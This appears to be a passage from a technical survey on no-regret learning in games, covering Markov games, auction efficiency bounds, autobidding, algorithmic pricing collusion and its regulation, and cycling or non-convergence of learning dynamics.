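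Researchers often divide play into episodes of a fixed number of steps. Regret then compares an agent's total payoff over many episodes with what the best single policy would have earned, counting that policy's effect on later states within each episode. An agent could in principle run multiplicative weights with one weight per policy, but 10 actions and 20 states already give 10²⁰ deterministic policies that depend only on the state, and general policies are far more numerous.

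General policies matter because the other agents keep learning. Suppose another agent always goes left in odd episodes and right in even ones. A policy that remembers that agent's first move in an episode can predict the rest, but a Markov policy, which uses only the current state, may not. Efficient algorithms can guarantee low regret against Markov policies. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee every agent low regret against all policies in every three-agent game. This holds even if the algorithm knows the game and controls all the agents, provided that they randomise independently within each episode. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes required grows exponentially with the number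 of agents, regardless of computing power.

The smoothness guarantee assumes that agents achieve low regret. In a general Markov game, they may be unable to do so in any reasonable time, which is a more serious obstacle than a weak bound.

Coarse correlated equilibria, which are easy to compute in ordinary games, can also become hard to find. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) that finding one is PPAD-hard if the joint policy may depend only on the current state and no agent may gain by deviating from any state. Even approximating one is hard for two agents who take turns, because they have no simultaneous actions to correlate and the problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. If the policy may also depend on the step number, the equilibrium can be computed by solving the last step first and working backwards.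 They also showed that agents with a shared source of randomness can learn such an equilibrium in polynomial time.

Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (July 2026) that finding a coarse correlated equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on the current state stays hard even when one agent alone controls how the state changes. Low-regret learning is still efficient in these games and, as in ordinary games, repeating a randomly chosen past round gives a coarse correlated equilibrium. Because the agents all repeat the same round, their behaviour is linked across states, and a rule based only on the current state doesn't describe it. The hardness result therefore doesn't prevent these agents from having low regret.

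### Markov games with a potential

Learning is also easier in Markov potential games. In these games, a single function of all the agents' policies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as an agent's long-run payoff whenever that agent alone changes its policy. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) studied agents who all adjust their policies at once, each in the direction that most increases its own payoff. If the steps are small enough, the combined updates increase the potential. After a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², the agents reach policies from which none can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. If they have to estimate the direction from samples of play, the bound on the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁶, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by a million.

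A game can be a potential game in every state without being one as a whole. Suppose agent 1 receives 1 in state X and nothing in state Y, while agent 2 receives the reverse, whatever they do. Each state alone is a potential game because actions don't affect current payoffs. But if matching actions lead to X and different actions lead to Y, agent 1 always wants to match and agent 2 always wants to differ, so the whole game has no potential. Leonardos and colleagues showed that the whole game does have a potential if every state is a potential game and the agents' actions don't affect how the state changes.

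*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) allows the potential to match each agent's gains only up to an error α. Agents see only their own costs, update their policies only for the current state, and never restart the system. One application is scheduling jobs on machines whose condition changes at random. The most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone, averaged over time, falls roughly as T^(−2/15), down to a floor that depends on α and other fixed errors. Reducing the part above the floor tenfold takes about 30 million times as many rounds. If agents can hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to T^(−1/4), and the same reduction takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

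These convergence results don't bound the social cost. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (2023) proves a price-of-anarchy bound for games in which each agent has its own state that the others can't affect. When one agent switches policy, the others' states and actions don't change, so one can check the smoothness condition separately at each step. The queues don't fit this model, because a queue that switches servers changes how long the others' packets wait.

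## Auctions and price competition among learning agents

Auctions need their own version of smoothness because bidders pay a seller, whose revenue is part of the group's welfare. In a first-price auction, everyone bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins the item and pays that bid. If a bidder who values the item at 100 wins it for 60, the bidder gains 40 and the seller gains 60, so welfare is 100. It equals the winner's value whatever the price. The auction loses welfare only if the item goes to someone who values it less than another bidder does.

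The bidder with the highest value can lose because bidders bid less than their values, and some cut their bids more than others. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an example where one bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and the other's anything from 0 to 200. At equilibrium, the first bidder cuts its bids less. With a value of 80, it bids about 46 and beats the second bidder, who bids about 43 with a value of 100.

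### The 63% guarantee

Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012), in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, proved by a smoothness argument that first-price auctions keep at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal welfare. Let v be the highest value and p the highest bid. Suppose the bidder with value v instead chose a random bid x between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − x). Winning with a bid of x gains v − x, which cancels the density. The bidder's expected gain is therefore the length of the range of winning bids, which is at least

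(1 − 1/e)v − p.

If p is above the whole range, the bidder gains nothing, which is more than this negative number. The other bidders' alternative is to bid zero, which can't lose them money. With these alternatives, the bidders would together earn at least (1 − 1/e) × optimum − revenue.

At equilibrium, the bidders earn at least as much as the alternatives would give them. Welfare is their total payoff plus the revenue, so adding the revenue to both sides gives

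welfare ≥ (1 − 1/e) × optimum.

The alternative bids don't depend on what the other bidders bid, so the bound extends to low-regret bidders, as in other smooth games. Average welfare can fall below this bound by at most the sum of the bidders' average regrets.

A bidder who knew the price p could do better by bidding just above it, which is why every pure equilibrium with known values is fully efficient. But bidding just above each day's price is not a fixed action, so low regret does not guarantee that a bidder does as well as this strategy would.

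### Many auctions at once

The 63% bound also holds when any number of sellers run separate first-price auctions at the same time without coordinating. Suppose a bidder wants only one of two cameras, each worth 100, and would get the first in the best overall allocation. In the proof, we treat the first camera as worth 100 to this bidder and the second as worth nothing. These stand-in values never overstate what a set of cameras is worth to the bidder, and they are exact for the best allocation. They also add up across auctions, so we can apply the single-auction inequality to each auction and sum the results. Such stand-in values always exist when extra items bring diminishing returns.

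With many simultaneous auctions, 63% is the best possible guarantee even at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose n bidders each want one of n identical items, and each picks one item at random to bid on. When n is large, about 37% of the items get no bids, like the idle servers in the earlier queuing model. If the auctions run one after another instead and each bidder wants one item, Syrgkanis and Tardos's guarantee halves to about 32%.

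The argument fails when items are worth more together, like a left and a right shoe. A bidder who tries to win both in separate auctions may pay for one and lose the other. Roughgarden and colleagues report that welfare can then be an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimum, and that no simple auction format guarantees a constant fraction. A format is "simple" here if the number of bids each bidder submits grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of items.

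### Exact bounds for a single item

For a single item, the guarantee depends on how bidders behave and on what they know about each other's values. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, each bidder knows its own value and the probability distribution of the others' values, and bids to maximise its expected payoff. The table gives the best possible guarantee in each case.

| Bidders' behaviour | Values | Guaranteed share of optimal welfare |
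|---|---|---|
| Nash or correlated equilibrium | Known to all | 100% |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Private and independent | 86.5% |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, no bids above value | Known to all | 81.4% |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium, any bids | Known to all | 63.2% |
| Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Private and correlated | 63.2% |

Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient*, proved the second result, whose exact value is 1 − 1/e². In their worst case, one bidder with a fixed high value faces many weaker bidders. Each weaker bidder is very unlikely to win, but together they win often enough to reduce welfare by 13.5%.

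*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) proved the results for correlated equilibria and for coarse correlated equilibria without overbidding. Low-regret bidders whose values stay fixed approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria even if they don't know each other's values.

Feldman and colleagues also found that the seller can receive little even when welfare is high. Suppose two bidders each value the item at 100 and always submit identical bids, with a coin toss deciding who wins. Their shared bid varies between 0 and 63, and the probability that it is at most x is 36.8/(100 − x). The bid averages 26.4, so each bidder gains an average of (100 − 26.4)/2 = 36.8 per round. A bidder who switched to any fixed bid x in that range would gain 100 − x with probability 36.8/(100 − x), which also averages 36.8. Neither bidder has regret and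 welfare is at its maximum, but the seller receives on average only about 26% of what the item is worth to either bidder.

Both bidders have swap regret. Whenever both bid 20, for example, either could win every time instead of half the time by bidding 21. In a correlated equilibrium, the seller always receives at least the second-highest value, which here is 100.

### Learning when values change

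An advertiser's value for an advertising slot may change with every person who views the page. Hartline, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games*, model this by replacing each bidder with a population that has one member for every possible value. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each population bids. Each member follows its own low-regret rule, so the population is equivalent to one bidder with a separate learner for each value.

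When there are several items, a bidder's part in the best allocation depends on the others' values, which it can't see. The proof therefore uses an alternative action in which the bidder draws imaginary values for the others from the true distributions, works out the best allocation for those values, and bids for its own part in it. If values are independent across bidders, the imaginary values work as well on average as the real ones. Every smooth auction then guarantees the same share of the average optimum as with fixed values. For simultaneous first-price auctions, that share is 63%.

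The learners don't need to know the distributions, but they need more time. With 100 equally likely values, each learner bids in only 1% of the rounds, so reaching a given average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds. With many items, the values must also be independent. Roughgarden and colleagues report that when values are correlated, some smooth auctions have no fixed guarantee as the numbers of bidders and items grow.

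### Second-price auctions and overbidding

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. For a single item, no bid is better than one's true value, and if everyone bids truthfully, the outcome is efficient. But it is also an equilibrium for a bidder with a value of 1 to bid 100 and a bidder with a value of 100 to bid 0. The first bidder wins for free, and the second would gain nothing by outbidding it, since it would have to pay 100. Welfare is then 1% of the optimum, so a welfare guarantee has to assume that bidders don't bid above their values.

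With that condition, Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that simultaneous second-price auctions keep at least half the optimal welfare, again assuming that items aren't worth more together. Suppose each bidder wants one item. As an alternative action, each could bid its true value on the item it would get in the best allocation, and zero on the rest. It would gain at least that value minus the current highest bid on the item. The bidders' payoffs at equilibrium therefore add up to at least the optimum minus the winning bids. Without overbidding, the winning bids add up to at most the welfare. Payoffs can't exceed welfare either, so

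welfare ≥ optimum − welfare.

A small example reaches this bound. One bidder values item A at 2 and item B at 1, the other values A at 1 and B at 2, and each wants only one item. If each bids 1 on its less valuable item and 0 on the other, both win their less valuable item for free and gain 1. Neither would gain more by outbidding the other for its preferred item, because it would pay 1 for something worth 2. Welfare is 2 out of a possible 4.

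*Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient* (2012) guarantees a quarter of the optimum for a broader class of bidders, whose value for two sets of items together never exceeds the sum of their separate values. It also assumes that bidders don't overbid. However, Roughgarden and colleagues note that overbidding can be rational when bidders bid in several second-price auctions at once.

### Automated bidders with a return target

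Many advertisers now give bidding software a goal instead of choosing bids themselves. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026), the software maximises the total value it wins, provided that this is at least τ times what it spends, where τ is the return-on-spend target. Such a bidder gets no benefit from money left over, so it will overpay for some items if bargains on others make up the difference.

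Suppose two automated bidders compete in 100 second-price auctions, each with a target of at least 1 unit of value per unit paid. The first values one item at 100 and each of the other 99 at 0.01. The second values those 99 at 1 each and the remaining item at 0. If the second bids its values and the first bids 1,000 times its values, the first wins everything. It pays 99 and receives 100.99 in value, so it meets its target. The second would have to pay 10 for an item worth 1 to it, so it can't win anything without missing its target. These bids are therefore an equilibrium, with a welfare of 100.99 when the optimum is 199. The example is adapted from one in *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026), in which the optimal welfare approaches twice the equilibrium welfare.

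Aggarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that the loss in second-price auctions is at most a factor of 2, as *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) reports. With a target of 1, no bidder can spend more than the value it receives. Bidders have no reason to bid below their value, because winning at such a price can't break this constraint. If an item goes to the wrong bidder, that bidder therefore pays at least the rightful winner's value. This means the optimum is at most the welfare plus the total payments. Since payments can't exceed the welfare, the optimum is at most twice the welfare. For higher targets, the bound applies to liquid welfare, which measures each bidder's winnings by the most it could pay for them while still meeting its target.

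Later work extended these bounds to bidders that also have a budget, according to *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025). *Tight Inapproximability* proves that finding an equilibrium with a better guarantee than the factor of 2 is computationally hard, so a platform may be unable to steer the bidders to one of the better equilibria.

### Estimating values from bids

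Nobody outside a company can observe how much a click on its ad is worth to it. Economists usually infer such values from bids in ad auctions by assuming that the bids are in equilibrium, but *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) assumes only that each bidder has low regret.

Suppose an advertiser pays 80 a day for 100 clicks. Auction records show that a lower bid would have brought 60 clicks for 30, and a higher one 120 clicks for 120. If the advertiser has no regret, the 40 clicks it gained over the lower bid were worth at least the extra 50 it paid, so a click is worth at least 1.25. The 20 extra clicks from the higher bid would have been worth at most the extra 40, so a click is worth at most 2. If we allow a regret of up to 10 a day, the range widens to between 1 and 2.5.

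Each alternative bid adds a constraint, and together the constraints determine which pairs of value and regret fit the data. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) calculates the set of such pairs for each of the nine bidders who changed their bids most often in each of six markets. To get a single estimate, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) picks the value that gives the smallest regret. This value was unique for all but one of the 120 bidders in its data.

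The method can't confirm that regret is low, because the smallest regret that fits the bids is only a lower limit on the true regret. The advertiser's bids are consistent with a value of 1.5 per click and no regret, but if a click is worth 3 to the advertiser, it loses at least 20 a day by not bidding higher.

### Sellers who exploit learning buyers

A seller who knows that a buyer is learning can exploit this by changing prices over time. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with one item for sale in every round. The buyer's value is 25 in half the rounds, 50 in a quarter and 100 in a quarter, so it averages 50. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 25 per round on average.

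The buyer has a separate learner for each value. Each learner is mean-based, meaning it rarely picks an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Multiplicative weights and Exp3 both work this way. The seller gives the item away for 600 rounds, then charges 100 for it in each of the next 600.

| Buyer's value | Gain per free round | Loss per paid round | When the learner stops buying |
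|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 75 | After 200 paid rounds |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | At the end |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | Never |

The seller makes a sale in each of the first 200 paid rounds and in half of the other 400. It earns 40,000, compared with 30,000 from the best fixed price. The buyer has no regret, because the learners for 25 and 50 end up with a total of zero, the same as if they had never bought. Braverman and colleagues raised revenue as close as desired to the buyer's entire value, which is 60,000 here, by adding more possible bids and staggering their cheap and expensive periods. The seller doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed.

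Welfare is almost optimal in this case because the buyer gets the item in nearly every round, so a welfare bound can hold even when the seller exploits the buyer. Low regret does limit how much the seller can take. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) explains that buyers can always bid zero, so low-regret buyers can't pay substantially more in total than the items are worth to them. Refusing to bid above value helps the buyer, but a seller who gradually lowers the minimum price can still earn 35,000 in the example.

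The learner for 50 lost money by buying at 100 long after the learner for 25 had stopped. By copying the learner for 25, it would have kept two thirds of its gains from the free rounds. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed a low-regret rule under which the buyer also has almost nothing to gain by acting as if its value were lower. The seller then faces the same constraints as in an auction where buyers do best by reporting their true values, and can't earn noticeably more than the best fixed price would bring.

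This condition resembles low swap regret, but it compares the buyer with its own behaviour at other values instead of replacing one action with another. If nobody has private information, low swap regret itself is enough. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* shows why with a game like this one, in which each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
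|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, the most it can average by committing to a fixed mix of Up and Down when the learner plays a best response. Against a mean-based learner, the leader can do better by playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. The learner starts with Left, whose total payoff reaches 50 in the first half. Then 50 rounds of Down bring that total back to zero, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its total is still far below zero from the first half, so the learner stays with Right. The leader earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for an average of 0.9 over all 1,000.

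The learner has almost no ordinary regret but large swap regret, because Middle would have been better in every round where it played Right. A learner with low swap regret would have switched to Middle. In general, we can group the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is low, each action is close to a best response to the leader's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner used it. The leader therefore can't average much more than its Stackelberg value in any large group. Games with private information require stronger conditions, such as the one Braverman and colleagues used.

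### Users who mislead their own agents

The owner of a learning agent can also gain by manipulating it. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who each tell a software agent their value and let it bid for them in repeated auctions. Users can gain by lying to their own agents in second-price auctions, but in first-price auctions they do best by telling the truth, whatever the other users report. People who bid directly are usually advised to do the opposite, bidding their true values in second-price auctions and less in first-price ones.

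All losing bids in a second-price auction earn the same payoff of zero, so an agent that keeps losing has no reason to give up its lower bids. Suppose two users value an item at 50 and 40. If the second user reports a value of 100 to their agent, that agent may come to win nearly every round. If the other agent's bids then average 30, the second user gains about 10 per round instead of almost nothing, but the item goes to the user who values it less.

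In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan also found incentives to misreport in other games. Guarantees based on the agents' low regret apply to the values users report, so they may imply little about welfare measured by the users' real values.

### High prices without threats

In price competition, learning agents can harm customers by keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simulated sellers using Q-learning can learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Each seller used Q-learning to estimate the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given recent prices. The sellers learned to punish a price cut with cuts of their own before gradually returning to high prices, which made undercutting unprofitable.

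Sellers who keep prices high through such threats have high regret, because regret calculations hold the rival's prices fixed and so leave out the punishment. But low ordinary regret doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 100. Competition should push the price close to zero. But if we reverse the auction example, in which bidders paid 26.4 on average, we get two sellers whose prices are random but always equal to each other, averaging 73.6, and neither seller has any regret. If both sellers have low swap regret, prices do become competitive, so some researchers have proposed algorithms with low swap regret as a standard for fair competition.

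*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran et al., 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if only one seller uses such an algorithm. Suppose its rival draws a price from the same distribution every round, whatever the learner does. For any p from 36.8 up to just below 100, the rival charges more than p with probability 36.8/p, and it charges exactly 100 in 36.8% of rounds. The learner then earns 36.8 per round on average with any price in that range. A tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 100 the learner's best choice.

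The learner therefore sells only when the rival charges 100. The rival makes the other 63% of sales, at an average price of about 58, and also earns about 36.8 per round. Customers pay 73.6 on average. The rival's prices can't contain a threat because they don't depend on what the learner does.

The rival acts as a Stackelberg leader. Low swap regret prevents a leader from earning more than its Stackelberg value, but here even that value requires high prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists when sellers choose their algorithms, so neither seller would gain by switching to another. They also proved that prices stay above the competitive level whenever the rival earns at least as much as it would from random pricing.

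### Auditing sellers by their regret

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* presents a proposal for regulating such markets without inspecting the sellers' code. A regulator would use each seller's data to test whether the seller has low calibrated regret, a form of swap regret. The regulator doesn't know the seller's costs but can infer them much as analysts infer bidders' values. It also has to estimate what other prices would have earned, so the seller must try enough different prices and record how likely it was to choose each one. Sellers whose prices move together don't automatically fail the test, because they may be responding to the same information about demand.

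In the example, the learner would pass the audit but its rival would fail. The rival earned 36.8 per round, but with the learner's prices held fixed, it could have earned nearly 100 by always charging slightly less than the learner. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) makes this point in reply to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, and adds that two sellers can't both have low calibrated regret while charging more than competitive prices.

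This reply shows that an audit of both sellers would catch the problem, but not whether the rival has done anything wrong. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that their result may require a new definition of collusion, since the rival makes no agreement or threat. A seller who charges a high price out of ignorance could also fail the audit. Current law focuses on explicit agreements, so penalising sellers for failing to compete would be a substantial change.

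Sellers could also pass the audit by imitating firms with higher costs. Suppose two sellers each have a real cost of 10 but use algorithms that treat it as 60. Competition would push their price down to about 60, and neither would have regret if regret were calculated using a cost of 60. The regulator would need independent evidence of their costs to catch them.

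## Games in which learning cycles and never settles

In some games, standard learning rules never settle on an equilibrium, but a bound based on low regret still holds. The oldest example concerns fictitious play, a rule from 1951 under which each agent plays a best response to how often the other has used each action so far. Foster and Young's *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* lists several kinds of games in which fictitious play converges to an equilibrium, including zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, and games where all agents have the same payoffs.

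### Shapley's game

In 1964, Shapley showed that fictitious play can fail to settle when two agents have three actions each. In the payoff table for his example, each cell gives the row agent's payoff and then the column agent's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents choose each action with probability one third. Suppose they start at Top and Left instead. The row agent has no reason to move, but the column agent would gain by playing Right. Once the column agent has played Right more often than Left, the row agent moves to Bottom. The column agent eventually responds by moving to Centre, and the agents keep cycling through six cells. The table shows how long they stay in each cell if they keep their current action when another is equally good.

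| Cell | Agent that receives 1 | Rounds in the first cycle | Rounds in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | Row | 1 | 29 |
| Top, Right | Column | 2 | 44 |
| Bottom, Right | Row | 4 | 66 |
| Bottom, Centre | Column | 7 | 98 |
| Middle, Centre | Row | 12 | 145 |
| Middle, Left | Column | 19 | 214 |

An agent changes its action only when the other's recent play outweighs the older record, and that record keeps growing. In the long run, the agents stay at each pair of actions about 1.466 times as long as at the one before, so each cycle takes nearly ten times as long as the last. The frequencies of the actions therefore never settle. By round 282, the row agent has played Middle in 11% of all rounds so far, and by round 641 in 61%.

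Both agents still have low regret. An agent's regret rises by 1 each time another action overtakes the one it is using, which happens less and less often. After 641 rounds, each agent's total regret is 6. The record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria while the agents keep cycling.

Shapley proved that fictitious play also cycles in a whole class of games with similarly ordered payoffs, so the failure doesn't depend on exact payoff values. It may depend on the starting strategies, though. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, reports that random mixed starting strategies led to equilibrium about a third of the time in one game of this class. In the experiments described in *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs of people who repeatedly played games of this kind also showed strong cycles, although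 their average play was close to equilibrium.

### Multiplicative weights in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Under fictitious play, the share of rounds in which each agent shows heads approaches one half, but agents who use multiplicative weights circle around the equilibrium.

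Let x and y be the agents' probabilities of showing heads. If they adjust continuously instead of in separate rounds, the quantity

x(1 − x) · y(1 − y)

never changes, because the first factor, x(1 − x), always grows at the same percentage rate at which the second shrinks, or the reverse. This product is 1/16 at equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, so agents who start away from equilibrium can't reach it. If they start at x = 80% and y = 50%, the product stays at 0.04, and both probabilities swing between 20% and 80% forever. When the first agent favours heads, the second shifts towards tails. The first then follows it to tails, and the second shifts back to heads.

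*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability, almost every learning path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Each agent's average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t. The result holds for a large family of continuous-time learning rules that includes multiplicative weights, and each agent may use a different rule from the family.

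The proof follows a small cloud of starting points, each described by the differences between the actions' total payoffs so far. As the agents learn, the cloud changes shape but keeps its volume, so it can't shrink to a point. A quantity like the product above stays constant, which keeps the cloud in a bounded region. Because the cloud moves forever in that region without losing volume, it must eventually overlap with where it has been.

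If no equilibrium uses every action, some actions die out and the agents keep moving among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that such learning can converge only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium.

Learning in separate rounds is even less stable than continuous learning. If we plot ln(x/(1 − x)) against ln(y/(1 − y)), the closed loops of continuous learning are convex curves around the equilibrium. Each round of multiplicative weights moves the agents along the tangent to their current loop, so they always land outside it. With a loss of 1 for losing a round, a loss of 0 for winning and a step size of 0.1, a loop near the equilibrium takes about 126 rounds, and the swings double in size about every 555 rounds. After 100,000 rounds, each agent shows the same side almost every time for several hundred rounds in a row.

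*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proved that this outward movement occurs in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions, even if the agents' step sizes differ or shrink over time. That paper and *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) both proved that with any constant step size, play ends up at the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability. Some modified rules stop the cycling in zero-sum games, as the next section explains.

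### Rules that use only an agent's own payoffs

A better rule might conceivably reach equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no rule can do so if it meets these conditions:

- It is uncoupled, so an agent's adjustment may depend on everyone's strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs.
- The adjustment depends only on current strategies, with no memory of earlier ones.
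- Strategies change smoothly in continuous time, and chance plays no part in how they change.
- Near an equilibrium, small deviations die out exponentially.

The theorem holds even for games with a single equilibrium. It doesn't assume that agents try to improve their payoffs, so it also covers learning rules that no sensible agent would use.

One of the proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three agents form a ring and each shows heads or tails. An agent receives 1 if its choice differs from the next agent's, and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins.

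Suppose one of agent 3's payoffs rises from 1 to 1.04. Agent 3 wants to differ from agent 1, and it is now indifferent between heads and tails only if agent 1 shows one side 51% of the time. The equilibrium therefore moves to 51% for agent 1 and stays at 50% for the others. A rule that converges must leave agent 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. But agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at rest at 51% in the original game when the others are at 50%.

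The same argument applies to agents 2 and 3, so no agent corrects its own small deviation. The agents can still react to each other's deviations, but these reactions only rotate or stretch a small region of strategies around the equilibrium, without shrinking its volume. The deviations therefore cannot all die out exponentially, because that would shrink the volume.

Relaxing any one of the theorem's conditions may avoid its conclusion. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, worked out what agents can achieve with randomness and memory. The table combines these results with the 2003 theorem.

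| What each agent's rule uses | Random choices | Goal | Possible in every game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs and current strategies | No | Nash equilibrium | No |
| Own payoffs and the last round's actions | Yes | Pure equilibrium, if one exists | No, though possible in almost all two-agent games |
| Own payoffs and the last two rounds' actions | Yes | Pure equilibrium, if one exists | Yes |
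| Own payoffs and a fixed number of past rounds | Yes | Approximate equilibrium in each round's probabilities | No |
| Own payoffs and a fixed amount of stored information | Yes | Approximate equilibrium in each round's probabilities | Yes |

Under the rule with two rounds of memory, an agent repeats its action if no agent changed its action between those rounds and its own action is a best response. Otherwise it picks an action at random. Eventually the agents play a pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then they stay there.

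This blind search can take extremely long. If each agent has two actions and the game has one pure equilibrium, 10 agents need about a million rounds on average and 20 agents about a trillion. The search also requires agents to try actions that look bad. In Jordan's game, merely barring agents from playing their currently worst action prevents convergence.

Agents that remember only a fixed number of past rounds can still bring the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium. To bring the probabilities in each round close to an equilibrium too, they need to store information that doesn't expire, such as the approximate equilibrium they have found.

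Agents can also reach a Nash equilibrium in special classes of games, such as zero-sum games, where an agent's own payoffs reveal the other agent's. Uncoupled rules with low swap regret reach the set of correlated equilibria in every game. Either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule has to include some coordination, which Hart and Mas-Colell jokingly call a "Coordination Conservation Law."

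### Rules that may use everyone's payoffs

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning rule converges to equilibrium in every game if it moves the agents' current strategies continuously, without randomness or memory. The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence, and it applies even when agents know all the payoffs and so can compute an equilibrium and move straight towards it.

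A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Under the strict definition of convergence, a learning rule converges only if the chain recurrent states are exactly the Nash equilibria.

The proof uses a game with two agents and three actions each, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the space of mixed strategies. That space has no holes. If all play gathered on the loop in the strict sense, one could continuously shrink the whole space onto something with the loop's shape. This is impossible, for the same reason that one can't shrink a disc onto its rim without tearing it. So under any learning rule, some play must cycle elsewhere, settle at a state that isn't an equilibrium, or move away from an equilibrium.

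The last possibility makes the theorem weaker than it first appears. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out that a rule can pick one equilibrium and send the agents straight to it from every starting point. In the game with the loop, this rule fails the strict definition only because the agents pass through the other equilibria without stopping. In almost all games, the equilibria are isolated points, and a version of the rule that slows the agents to a halt at every equilibrium also meets the strict definition.

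Accepting approximate equilibria doesn't remove the obstacle. The theorem's preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), shows that an analogous result holds for approximate equilibria in which agents could still gain up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. The result also holds for a range of games with payoffs close to the original game's. But the paper's definition of convergence requires every approximate equilibrium to be chain recurrent. A rule that leads all agents to one exact equilibrium doesn't meet that requirement, though most people would say it converges.

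Such a rule is hard to use in practice because it has to find an equilibrium before the agents can take their first step. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable because a rule that converged in every game, with each step computable in polynomial time, would imply that P equals PPAD and that equilibria are easy to compute. The conjecture is hard to prove because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them.

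They did prove a weaker result. If such a rule came with an easily computed quantity that improved at every step, as the potential does in congestion games, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem. Every problem in PPAD would then also be in PLS, which researchers doubt. They also showed that the standard method of proof, which uses only a rule's next step at chosen points, is unlikely to settle the full conjecture.

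*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes predicting chain recurrent states instead of equilibria. Unlike equilibria, these states always describe where play ends up under a given learning rule. However, the prediction can be too vague to rule anything out. In matching pennies with continuous multiplicative weights, for example, every state is chain recurrent.

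### Chaos and unpredictability

Learning can also be chaotic, which makes it harder to predict than a cycle. Tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, so a long-range forecast would require impossibly precise knowledge of the start. This can happen even in rock-paper-scissors. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, Sato and colleagues found in 2002 that the learning path can be simple or complex depending on where it starts, and that it can be chaotic when the game is zero-sum.

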